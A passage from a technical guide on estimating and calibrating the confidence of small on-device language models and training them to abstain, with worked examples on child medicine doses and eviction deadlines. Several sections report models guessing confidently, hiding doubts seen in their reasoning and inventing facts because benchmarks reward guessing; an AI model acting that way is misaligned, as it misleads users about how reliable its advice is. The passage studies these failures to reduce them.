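All these signals assess the answer, but sometimes the question leaves out information the model needs. Ren and colleagues describe a patient who mentions only stomach pain and fever. "Food poisoning" may be correct, but appendicitis fits the same facts, and none of the 27 signals they compared checks whether the patient has said enough. Their method, MedConf, retrieves the typical symptoms of the proposed disease and has the model mark each one as supported, missing or contradicted, which requires a medical library on the device. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs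 in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) proposes a lighter method, P(Sufficient), which has the model judge whether the information so far makes this the only correct answer. If the parent has not given the child's weight, P(Sufficient) should be low even when P(True) is high, and the app can then ask for the weight.

### Agreement among repeated samples

A program can choose a model's tokens partly at random, so that the same question can produce different answers. If five runs give five different notice periods for an eviction, the model's confidence in any one of them is low.

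The crudest measure is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Semantic entropy first groups the samples by meaning and then applies the entropy formula to the groups. Suppose the tenant's question yields "14 days", "14 days", "two weeks", "7 days" and "30 days". Grouping these by wording gives four groups with shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and an entropy of 1.92 bits. Grouping them by meaning puts "two weeks" with "14 days", so the shares become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy falls to 1.37 bits. With five samples, semantic entropy ranges from 0 bits when all the answers mean the same thing to 2.32 bits when they all differ in meaning.

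Comparing several sampled answers to the same question gives one of the strongest confidence signals when it works. Althoubi took eight samples per question and found average AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.88 for the entropy over answers, on mathematics, science and general-knowledge tests with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Meyer and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79 with only three extra samples.

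The drawback is time. Mudgal's method used about 640 tokens per question, compared with 2 to 120 for a single answer. At the speed Google gives for MedGemma 2 on a phone, 640 tokens take 35 seconds, and longer once the phone gets hot. Comparing free-text answers also requires a way to tell whether two answers mean the same thing, usually another model that checks whether each implies the other.

### Second Guess

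Aravindan and Kejriwal published a test of stability that takes less computation in May 2026. In Second Guess, the app asks the model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with "I don't know" inserted at a random place among the options. If the model picks the same answer both times, the app shows it. Otherwise, the app abstains. The test doesn't need access to the model's probabilities.

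They tested it on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B from 2024 and on Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3-4B from 2025. Each model answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, which range from common sense to graduate-level science. Per 100 questions, the method cut errors from 40 to 20 on average and withheld about 9 right answers. It showed only 71 answers, so selective risk fell less, from 40% to 29%.

Across all 1,600 questions, the models changed 471 answers, but only 32 of those to "I don't know". The useful signal was whether an answer changed at all, because half of the wrong answers changed (322 of 644) but only 16% of the right ones did (149 of 956). Relying on the models to choose the extra option lowered errors only from 40 to 38 per 100 questions.

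Second Guess lowered composite risk, which counts withheld right answers as well as errors, from 40% to 29%. Abstaining when token entropy was high lowered it to 35% at best. Asking the model to accept or reject its own answer lowered it to 33%, but that figure looks too low. On one benchmark, Llama kept 58 of its 80 right answers and 9 wrong ones under this method, a composite risk of 31%, but Aravindan and Kejriwal list 9%. They seem to have left out the withheld right answers, so the lead of Second Guess is probably larger than they report.

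Second Guess helped most where the model was weakest. On the hardest benchmark, Llama's composite risk fell from 68% to 42%, while Qwen3-4B, which answered 86% of common-sense questions correctly, did not improve. Second Guess also kept working after further training on the benchmarks, whereas token entropy became almost useless.

The tests covered only multiple choice, without written reasoning steps. A parent types a question without options, so an app would have to judge whether two free-text answers mean the same thing, which Aravindan and Kejriwal did not try. They also did not check whether asking twice with the options in a different order would work as well. Inserting an option shifts the letters of the others, and some models choose certain positions more often (the next section describes averaging over answer orders, which deals with this). Second Guess gives only a yes or no and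 cannot be made stricter. An unchanged answer was right 71% of the time. If that held for children's doses, it would meet the threshold of 0.5 for the parent without help but not the 0.9 for the parent near a pharmacy.

Multiple-choice questions also reward guessing, which limits every confidence signal. Althoubi estimates the share of questions a model can answer without guessing as (a − c) / (1 − c), where a is its accuracy and c is the chance of a lucky guess. With four options and 50% accuracy, the model can answer a third of the questions by this estimate and guesses another sixth correctly, so a third of its right answers are luck. No signal can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.83. Some of the 9 right answers that Second Guess withheld were probably lucky guesses, and it was correct to withhold those.

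### Errors that every sample repeats

Agreement methods measure only how much the answers vary, so a consistently wrong answer gets the same score as a consistently right one, however many samples the app draws. If the model regularly confuses two strengths of a children's medicine, five samples will contain the same wrong dose. Semantic entropy will be 0, and the app will show the parent that dose with the highest possible confidence. Second Guess would probably accept it too.

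Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called a model's standard answer a consistent error if it was wrong and 15 random samples all had the same meaning as it. They then tested how well each signal separated right answers from consistent errors and from other errors. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, on science questions.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
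|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy does worse than chance at telling consistent errors from right answers because consistent errors hardly vary, while some right answers vary a little and so look less certain. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors.

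Some consistent errors come from what is common in the training data. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports only a fever, which could mean flu, a cold or pneumonia. The model answers "flu" nearly every time because flu appears so often in medical text. Reasoning can also make errors more consistent. Althoubi found that two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B to the same mathematics problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. Reasoning also made errors rarer, so it may still be worth using, but agreement between answers is then less useful for detecting the errors that remain.

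### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute to produce each token. The developer runs the model on questions with known answers, marks each reply right or wrong, and trains the probe to predict the mark. Tan and colleagues used the activations at the last token of the answer, from whichever layer worked best. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation to a run.

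A model's activations may be a better guide to its confidence than its output. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that activations just before the answer contain information about confidence that is missing from both token probabilities and stated confidence. Their models had at least 27 billion parameters, so the finding is only suggestive for models that run on a phone. But in the table above, the probe was the best signal for an 8-billion-parameter model, and its performance fell the least on consistent errors.

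A probe learns from particular questions and may do worse on others. Tan and colleagues trained one on trivia and applied it to science, and its AUROC on consistent errors fell from 0.79 to 0.73. Someone who trains a probe on exam questions should therefore test it again on real questions from parents or tenants. Probes can also do worse when the model reasons at length. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tests probes that read activations before the model begins to answer, which would let an app decline without generating anything. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort, a simple linear probe reached an AUROC of only 0.64, although a more flexible one reached 0.76.

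A second model may help detect errors that the first makes consistently. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. When Tan and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B's answers through a 3-billion-parameter Llama and combined the two probes, the AUROC on consistent errors rose from 0.83 to 0.85. This gain is small given that the second model also takes up memory on the phone.

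### Long answers

Most of these results are for single short answers. Advice about an eviction or a pension may contain a dozen claims over several paragraphs, most of them harmless. According to *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), the usual methods split the answer into sentences or claims, score each one, and combine the scores.

Averaging confidence across the claims in a reply can hide a doubtful one. Suppose a reply about a child's fever makes ten claims. Nine are each 98% likely to be right, but the tenth, the dose, is only 40% likely. The average is 92%, which would pass a 90% threshold. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98⁹ × 0.4, or 33%. Using the lowest score instead would catch the dose, but it would also reject a reply over a doubtful remark about room temperature. The app also needs a way to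 identify which claims could cause harm if wrong, because no confidence signal measures that.

Splitting an answer into claims is also difficult. In *IUQ* (2026), the model lists the claims in its own answer, and the program then asks it about each one separately so that the surrounding text can't influence the reply. The list can be imperfect, for instance when a year and a place of birth stay together as one claim. Checking ten claims with five samples each also takes 50 more runs. *AGSC* (2026) avoids some of this work by splitting only the doubtful sentences and skipping those that seem irrelevant, but it still needs several complete answers for comparison.

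Even with a perfect list of claims, the confidence scores would be weak. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports AUROCs of roughly 0.45 to 0.7 for single claims in many models, with better results for whole lines. Meyer and colleagues likewise found only a modest difference in confidence between supported and contradicted claims in biographies.

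An app can avoid part of the difficulty when a question asks for a dose, deadline or sum of money. It can have the model give only that figure first, score the model's confidence in it, and let the model write the explanation only if the score is high enough. This doesn't catch dangerous claims that the explanation adds, such as a suggestion to take a second medicine.

### Comparing the signals

Combining confidence signals does not remove the need to choose among them. Althoubi's formula combines six signals, but it ranked answers no better than agreement alone on benchmarks other than the one he used to fit it. The cost column below counts computation beyond generating the answer once.

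| Signal | Extra cost | Access needed | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | None | Token probabilities | An average hides one doubtful token, and synonyms split the probability |
| Stated confidence | A few tokens | Text only | Close to 100% for nearly every answer in most small models |
| P(True) | One short run | Probabilities of two replies | Wrong answers often outrank right ones |
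| P(Sufficient) | One short run | Probabilities of two replies | Covers missing facts, not false knowledge |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | Several further answers and a comparison of meanings | Text only | Consistent errors look certain |
| Second Guess | One further run | Text only | Tested only on multiple choice, with no adjustable threshold |
| Probe | Almost none after training | Activations and a set of marked answers | Weaker on new subjects and after long reasoning |
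| Scoring claim by claim | One run to split the answer and at least one per claim | Depends on the signal used | Poor at ordering single claims, and does not show which one is dangerous |

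## How to calibrate the version that ships

The threshold rule assumes that answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right about nine times in ten, and few raw confidence signals meet that condition. A developer can correct the signal by fitting a short formula to questions with known answers. The correction holds only for one version of the assistant, because quantization, a new prompt or a different mix of questions can change how confidence relates to accuracy.

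### Measuring calibration

To draw a reliability diagram, the developer sorts test answers into bins by confidence and plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. For a perfectly calibrated model, all the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, in which each bin counts in proportion to its number of answers:

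ECE = sum over bins of (answers in the bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score, but only the Brier score reflects how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the earlier example of a hundred questions, the assistant had an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.158. A model that gave every question a confidence of 0.65 would also have an ECE of 0, but its Brier score would be 0.228.

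Both numbers are averages, so they can look good even when the model's confidence is badly wrong in the range that matters. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 answers about health.

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 540 | 405 | 75% | 0 |
| 0.45 | 400 | 180 | 45% | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the assistant shows only the 60 answers in the top row, and 18 of them are wrong. For the parent near a pharmacy, each of these answers loses 2 on average (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9). Yet the ECE looks excellent at 0.015 (0.06 × 0.25), and correcting the top row would only lower the Brier score from 0.217 to 0.213.

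A reliability diagram would show the problem in the top row, but errors that cancel out within a bin can stay hidden. The 540 answers in the middle row might consist of 440 about general health, of which 352 are right (80%), and 100 about doses, of which 53 are right (53%). Together, 75% are right, which matches the model's average confidence and puts the bin exactly on the diagonal. The developer therefore needs a separate diagram for each kind of question, and has to check the answers above the threshold most carefully.

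### Fitting a logistic curve

The usual correction passes the raw signal z through a logistic curve:

p = σ(αz + β), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here z can be the log-odds of the raw confidence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong. A raw confidence of 0.88 corresponds to z = 2. With α = 0.5 and β = −0.4, the corrected confidence is σ(0.5 × 2 − 0.4) = σ(0.6), or 0.65. An α below 1 pulls extreme confidences towards 0.5, and a negative β lowers all confidences. A fitting program looks for the α and β that make the recorded outcomes, right or wrong, most probable.

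With these values, an answer needs a raw confidence of more than 0.994 to pass a threshold of 0.9. The assistant will decline more often after the correction only because its raw confidence was too high. The ranking of the answers stays the same as long as α is positive.

The curve can also combine several signals, each with its own α. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) tested this at Intel with three signals: the entropy over the answer options, the probability of the top option, and its lead over the second. They used Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B with 8-bit weights, fitted the curves on half of 8,398 multiple-choice questions, and measured the results on the other half.

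| Confidence | ECE, 0.6B | Brier, 0.6B | ECE, 1.7B | Brier, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability of the top option | 0.181 | 0.260 | 0.212 | 0.235 |
| Curve with entropy only | 0.032 | 0.222 | 0.073 | 0.186 |
| Curve with all three signals | 0.014 | 0.221 | 0.021 | 0.178 |

The correction takes almost no computation on the phone and removes most of the calibration error, though one signal was not enough for the larger model. Khan and T did not try fitting with fewer than 4,199 questions, but a curve with two to four adjustable numbers probably needs far fewer.

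Good calibration did not make the smaller model's advice reliable. Even in the most confident third of its answers, 30% were wrong, so a calibrated confidence would rarely exceed 0.9. With a threshold of 0.9, the assistant would decline nearly every question. That is the right behaviour for a model this weak, but it gives people little reason to install it.

### What four bits did to Qwen3

If a developer calibrates the original 16-bit model and then quantizes it, the calibration curve may no longer fit the version that ships. In *Bits or permutations?*, another Intel study, Khan, L and Misri (2026) measured how far confidence and accuracy can diverge. They rounded the weights of the same two Qwen3 models to fewer bits and asked each version 1,200 four-option multiple-choice questions. The table shows the results for the 0.6B model.

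| Bits per weight | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | ECE after averaging four answer orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 49.4% | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 51.2% | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 35.1% | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 25.4% | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.05 |

At four bits the model lost 14 points of accuracy while its average confidence stayed the same, so the extra calibration error comes entirely from the lost accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B lost only 5.6 points at four bits, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.24 to 0.28.

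Neither model lost accuracy at six bits. Both scored slightly higher than at 16 bits, but Khan and colleagues could not explain this and do not count it as an improvement. Six bits would be safer where memory allows, but many phones have too little. A model with 8 billion parameters would take up about 6.25 gigabytes at six bits, including the scale factors for each block of weights, and an iPhone 15 Pro allows an app only 5.94 gigabytes. A developer may have to choose between a larger model at four bits and a smaller one at six, and should calibrate both before deciding.

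### Averaging over answer orders

Much of the damage at four bits came from a bias toward one letter. The 4-bit 0.6B model chose option A in 78% of cases, regardless of which answer was listed there. To cancel such a bias, Khan and colleagues asked each question four times, shifting the options by one place each time so that each answer appeared once under each letter. They then averaged the four probabilities for each answer.

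One question was what would be most useful at home during a power failure. The 4-bit model chose A in all four orders, so it was right only once, when "flashlights and extra batteries" was option A. When the probabilities were averaged across the orders, that answer still ranked first, at 0.38 against 0.24 for the next. Across all the questions, averaging raised the 4-bit model's accuracy from 35% to 48% and its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.66, and cut its ECE from 0.33 to 0.09. Averaging did not help the 3-bit model, which was guessing. That model's ECE fell to 0.05 only because its average confidence dropped to 0.31, close to its accuracy of 26%.

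One extra run can improve a model's confidence estimate. Khan and T shifted the answer options by one place and used the probability that the second run gave to the first answer. This raised the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.73 for the 0.6B model and from 0.77 to 0.81 for the 1.7B model. Recording only whether the answer changed gave 0.66 and 0.71, worse than entropy from a single run. Second Guess, which inserts "I don't know" among the options, also records only whether the answer changes, so an app that can read probabilities may get a better estimate from the same two runs.

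Averaging over different orders of the answer options requires a list of options, which a parent's question about a dose doesn't have. An app could sample several answers and list them as options, as in the variant of P(True) described earlier, and then rotate the list. Neither Intel study tested this.

### Why other studies found smaller effects

Singh and Sajjad's *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (August 2025) is more reassuring. They compared models of about 3 to 7 billion parameters at 4, 8 and 16 bits and found that calibration generally changed little. They measured it with adaptive calibration error, which works like ECE but puts the same number of answers in each bin. Lower precision left the Qwen2.5 models' calibration the same or worse but tended to improve Mistral 7B's. Accuracy and confidence sometimes changed a lot. Llama 2 7B at four bits, for example, lost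 14% in accuracy and 13% in confidence when classifying toxic comments. All these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures are out of date, but newer results also contain many small changes in both directions.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on five datasets, quantizing each model to four and eight bits. Of the 80 changes in expected calibration error (ECE), only 11 were clearly different from zero, compared with about 4 expected by chance. Six of the 11 were improvements.

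The rounding method probably explains part of the gap between these results and the Intel figures. Khan and colleagues simulated the simplest kind, with evenly spaced values, and point out that better methods lose less at three and four bits. Singh and Sajjad used NF4, as did Abbas and colleagues. NF4 is a common 4-bit format that spaces its 16 values to suit the usual distribution of weights. Model size also matters, as the gap between the two Qwen3 models shows.

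The question format also has a large effect on the measured results. The Intel studies had the models choose a letter, while Abbas and colleagues measured calibration by scoring the text of each option separately, which prevented a preference for the letter A from affecting the result. When they tried both formats on the same 2,000 questions, quantizing SmolLM2-1.7B to four bits appeared to raise its accuracy by 9.8 points with one format and lower it by 13.6 with the other. The largest calibration loss they found, an increase of 0.154 in ECE, also came from a shifted preference. On a set of yes-or-no questions where 62% of the correct answers were "Yes", quantization reduced a tiny model's "Yes" answers from 58% to 19%. Adding a constant to its score for "Yes" turned the loss into a small improvement.

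Quantization looks more harmful when judged by how often calibration gets worse than by how much. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) quantized eight models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters to four bits and tested them on nine datasets. Depending on the method, ECE got worse in 58% to 67% of the model-dataset pairs and the Brier score in 78% to 86%. These counts include tiny changes, so they don't contradict Abbas and colleagues. The Brier score probably got worse more often because it also reflects lost accuracy.

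Yang and colleagues also found a risk specific to abstention, which is that quantization can change whether a model judges a question answerable. Some quantization methods run sample text through the model to decide how to round the weights. Engineers call this text calibration data, but it has nothing to do with calibrating confidence. On questions about a passage that might not contain the answer, models quantized with encyclopedia text agreed with the originals 74% of the time on whether the question was answerable. Agreement rose to 85% when three quarters of the sample was questions the original model was unsure about. Fitting a curve to correct the confidence afterwards cannot repair this damage, because it does not change the chosen answer.

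Quantization might also change how reliable a model's confidence is in different subjects. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama 3 8B the same 3,000 trivia questions at about 5 bits and at 16. Of four subject areas, the arts had the lowest M-ratio at 5 bits and the highest at 16. M-ratio measures how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, relative to how well the model knows the area. But the ranking by AUROC did not change, and no area's AUROC moved by more than 0.04.

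Much of the change in ranking may come from the M-ratio itself. Science ranked last in an earlier test of the same model at the same five-bit precision, with a ratio of 0.79, but first on the new questions, with 1.35. Cacioli had trained the model specifically to improve its confidence on science questions and found no benefit. A developer who wants to know whether legal questions need more work than medical ones should compare the quantized model's AUROC and ECE in each field.

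None of these studies tested Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 or MedGemma 2. Their results also disagree too much to predict how a new model will respond, so the developer has to measure calibration on the finished file.

### Setting a limit on wrong answers

A fitted curve may still be somewhat wrong. Conformal risk control instead chooses a threshold by counting errors, so it works even if the confidence values are badly calibrated. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that keeps selective risk below a chosen level with a stated probability.

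The developer starts with a calibration set of labelled questions that were not used to fit the curve. For each possible threshold, the program counts how many of these questions the assistant would answer and how many of those answers would be wrong. It then computes an upper bound on the error rate, which is the highest true rate that would still produce so few errors 5% of the time. The program selects the loosest threshold whose bound stays within the limit.

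| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Observed selective risk | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| 0.8 | 140 | 7 | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.7 | 160 | 12 | 7.5% | 11.9% |

The method picks a threshold of 0.8. At 0.7 the observed risk is also below 10%, but with only 160 answers the true risk could well be above 10%. Even with no errors, it takes at least 29 answers to get the upper bound on the risk below 10%, and 59 to get it below 5%. Ruling out rare but severe errors takes far more answers.

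The guarantee applies to average accuracy across everything the assistant answers. It doesn't mean that each answer is 90% likely to be right or that advice on doses is as safe as advice on storage, and it doesn't account for how much harm an error does. With more data, a threshold of 0.7 might pass, but 5 of the 20 answers it adds to those at 0.8 are wrong. With b = 1 and h = 9, each added answer would have an average net benefit of −1.5 (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 9). The safer answers offset these losses in the average, but that doesn't help the parents who receive the riskier ones. It therefore makes sense to set the threshold with the formula for benefit and harm and use the conformal bound to check the overall error rate.

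Salem and colleagues tested the method in July 2026 on 1,172 school science questions, with a limit of 10% and three models at three precisions. They chose a new threshold at each precision and repeated the test on 500 random splits of the questions. The table gives the average coverage.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85% | 81% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 70% | 62% |
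| Gemma 3 4B | 29% | 21% | 6% |

Average selective risk stayed between 2.5% and 7% throughout. Gemma's accuracy fell only from 78% to 74% at four bits, but its coverage fell by four fifths, so someone who checked only accuracy would have approved a model that declines 94% of questions.

In 8% to 15% of the splits, more than 10% of the answers were wrong, although the method is supposed to allow this only 5% of the time. A likely reason is that the program tries 100 thresholds on the same questions and keeps the loosest one that passes, which makes it more likely that a threshold passes by luck. Salem and colleagues instead attribute the excess to a loose bound on a small calibration set, but a loose bound would cause fewer failures. The test halves also contained fewer than 600 questions each, so some will have gone over 10% by chance even when the true rate was lower. A developer can avoid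 the problem of testing many thresholds on the same questions by choosing the threshold on one set and computing the bound for that single threshold on another.

### When users ask different questions

The guarantee holds only if the users' questions resemble the calibration set as closely as if both were drawn at random from the same pool. Salem and colleagues broke this condition in several ways. In one test, they chose a threshold using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then made half of the test questions hard. With this change, Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47% of the splits and Llama in 32%. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level reduced both figures to zero.

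Changing the prompt can harm calibration as much as changing the questions. Asking Qwen3-4B to reason step by step while keeping the old threshold raised the share of its answers that were wrong from 7% to 20%. A new threshold brought the error rate back to 7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions.

A threshold can also be too strict, so that the assistant answers almost nothing. With a threshold set on a harder, more academic test, Llama answered only 29% of the science questions, and Qwen3-4B and Gemma answered none. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which tested a larger Qwen3 model, likewise distinguishes success on one set of trivia questions from reliable abstention across datasets. Labelled questions from the new subject solve the problem if there are enough of them. For Llama, 25 were too few to set any threshold, 50 gave a coverage of 28%, and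 500 gave 70%.

For an offline assistant, it is hard to make the calibration questions resemble the ones users will ask, and harder to verify that they do. Exam questions are complete and carefully worded, while a tenant may type only "got a letter, do i have to leave". The developer cannot see the questions people ask after release, so nobody will notice when they drift away from the calibration set.

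Setting a separate threshold for each group protects against changes in the mix of groups, but it reduces coverage. Salem and colleagues' method does this and makes each bound stricter to account for the number of groups. It eliminated violations for Qwen3-4B, but coverage fell from 85% to 48%. A single threshold with the same coverage protected the groups about as well, so most of the benefit came from answering fewer questions.

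### The procedure before release

1. **Quantize first.** Settle the file format, the number of bits, the prompt, the program that runs the model and whether it reasons before answering. If the quantization method uses sample text, include questions from the app's own fields that the original model finds doubtful.

2. **Collect labelled questions for each field.** Medicine, law and money need separate sets, in the words that users would choose and with the same missing facts. Professionals should supply the labels and recheck the disputed ones. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels at random, Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 85% to 57%, and at 10% it fell to 9%. Random mistakes at least make the assistant too cautious, but a label that repeats the model's own error makes it look safer than it is.

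3. **Run the questions as a phone would.** That means one at a time, with the final file and program. With one common 8-bit method, Abbas and colleagues changed up to 6.4% of a model's choices merely by rearranging which questions it processed together. A server that handles questions in batches may therefore produce different answers from the phone.

4. **Fit the curve and set the thresholds.** Use one part of each field's questions for this and keep the rest untouched. If a field has too few questions for its own curve, use a shared curve with a stricter threshold for that field.

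5. **Check by group on the untouched questions.** For each field, language and level of severity, record the coverage, the number of wrong answers above the threshold and the upper bound on selective risk. If a group fails, raise its threshold or have the assistant decline all its questions. Anyone who keeps adjusting until every group passes needs fresh questions for the final check.

6. **Freeze everything together.** The model file, prompt, settings, curve and thresholds make up one version, and a change to any of them means going back to step 3. An update has to replace them all at once, because a phone with new weights and an old curve has an uncalibrated assistant.

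## How to train a model to say it does not know

An app can use a calibrated threshold to decide whether to show each answer, without changing the model. A developer can also train the model to write "I don't know". This training has to overcome the model's tendency to guess, because most of the scoring that developers use to train and compare models rewards guessing.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing, so an unsure student should always guess. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they checked give no credit for "I don't know". When they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

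Some of these errors start in the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but training it to score well on benchmarks teaches it to guess.

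Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to the tenant having 14 days to respond to the eviction notice. The table compares the score for guessing with the score for "I don't know", which is 0 in each case.

| Reward for a right answer | Reward for a wrong answer | Average reward for guessing | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | −9 | 0.4 − 5.4 = −5.0 | 90% |

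The last column follows from the earlier threshold formula. With b = 1, h = λ (the penalty for a wrong answer) and d = 0, it becomes:

guess if p > λ / (1 + λ)

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the threshold t in every question and deduct t / (1 − t) points for a mistake.

Stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt does little by itself to make a model say it does not know. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), Mohamadi, Wang and Li told eleven leading models that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, declined 6.6% of medical questions when the stated penalty was 1 and 5.9% when it was 5, although a higher penalty should make it decline more.

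### How reasoning training affects abstention

Developers often improve a model's reasoning by rewarding it for correct answers that a program can check. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested how this training affects abstention, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, the user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. A model passes if it declines to answer, expresses doubt or points out what is missing.

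Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the non-reasoning models they came from. They also abstained less in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had made them more accurate. Their written reasoning often included doubts, but their final answers were definite and sometimes relied on invented facts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain.

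Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved in the early stages, then fell after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Model size made almost no difference to abstention between 8 and 405 billion parameters, so a small model is not at a particular disadvantage. On MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing details, some models almost never abstained. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, but training a newer model with the same reward would also encourage guessing.

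### Labelling what the model knows

R-Tuning, an early remedy, teaches abstention by example. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, describe these steps:

1. Run the model once on training questions with known answers.
2. Write a training text for each question that contains the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model got it right and "I am unsure" if it did not.
3. Train the model to reproduce these texts.
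4. In use, let the model answer, ask whether it is sure, and read the probability of each reply.

In another version, an expression of uncertainty replaces the answer to each question the model got wrong, so the model learns to decline outright.

If the model answers each question only once, its lucky guesses are labelled "sure" along with the answers it knows. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried asking each question ten times and labelling the half of the questions with the most varied answers "unsure".

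A model has to know some of a subject before labels can teach it which parts it knows. R-Tuning did little for the smallest model tested, a 3-billion-parameter model from 2023. The R-Tuning paper ranked the model's answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge, by confidence and measured average precision, the average share of right answers going down the list. Average precision was 25.0% with R-Tuning and 24.2% with ordinary training, about what blind guessing would give. For a model with 13 billion parameters, R-Tuning raised it from 51.9% to 68.9%.

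The labels also apply only to the version of the model that produced them. Further training changes which questions a model can answer correctly, and quantization can too, so some "sure" labels from the 16-bit version may be wrong for the version on the phone.

### Three-way rewards

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels. The model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, give 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. They use a common method called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and compares them with each other:

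advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model answers the tenant's question four times, with two wrong answers and two abstentions. If everything except a right answer gets a reward of −1, all four rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing. With the three-way reward, the average is −0.5, so the abstentions get an advantage of +1 and the wrong answers −1. An abstention scores above the average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

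Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, on a set of factual questions called CRAG. The table shows their results when the model had no documents to consult, which is how most offline assistants work.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 53% |
| Copying correct answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% | 71% |
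| R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% | 60% |
| Reward for right answers only | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% | 57% |
| Three-way reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 30% |

The three-way reward removed most wrong answers and very few right ones. R-Tuning made the model decline more often, but it declined so many questions it could have answered that selective risk rose. In another test, a model trained with R-Tuning declined 91% of a set of school mathematics problems, although it had solved 83% of them before that training.

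The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar questions. On MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, 66% of the answers the model gave were wrong, even though this reward makes answering worthwhile only when more than half are right. Wei and colleagues also added fixed labels to the three-way reward to mark what the model knew. On CRAG with documents, this lowered the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones from 37.2% to 32.7%. They attribute the drop to the labels, which stayed the same while the model's knowledge changed.

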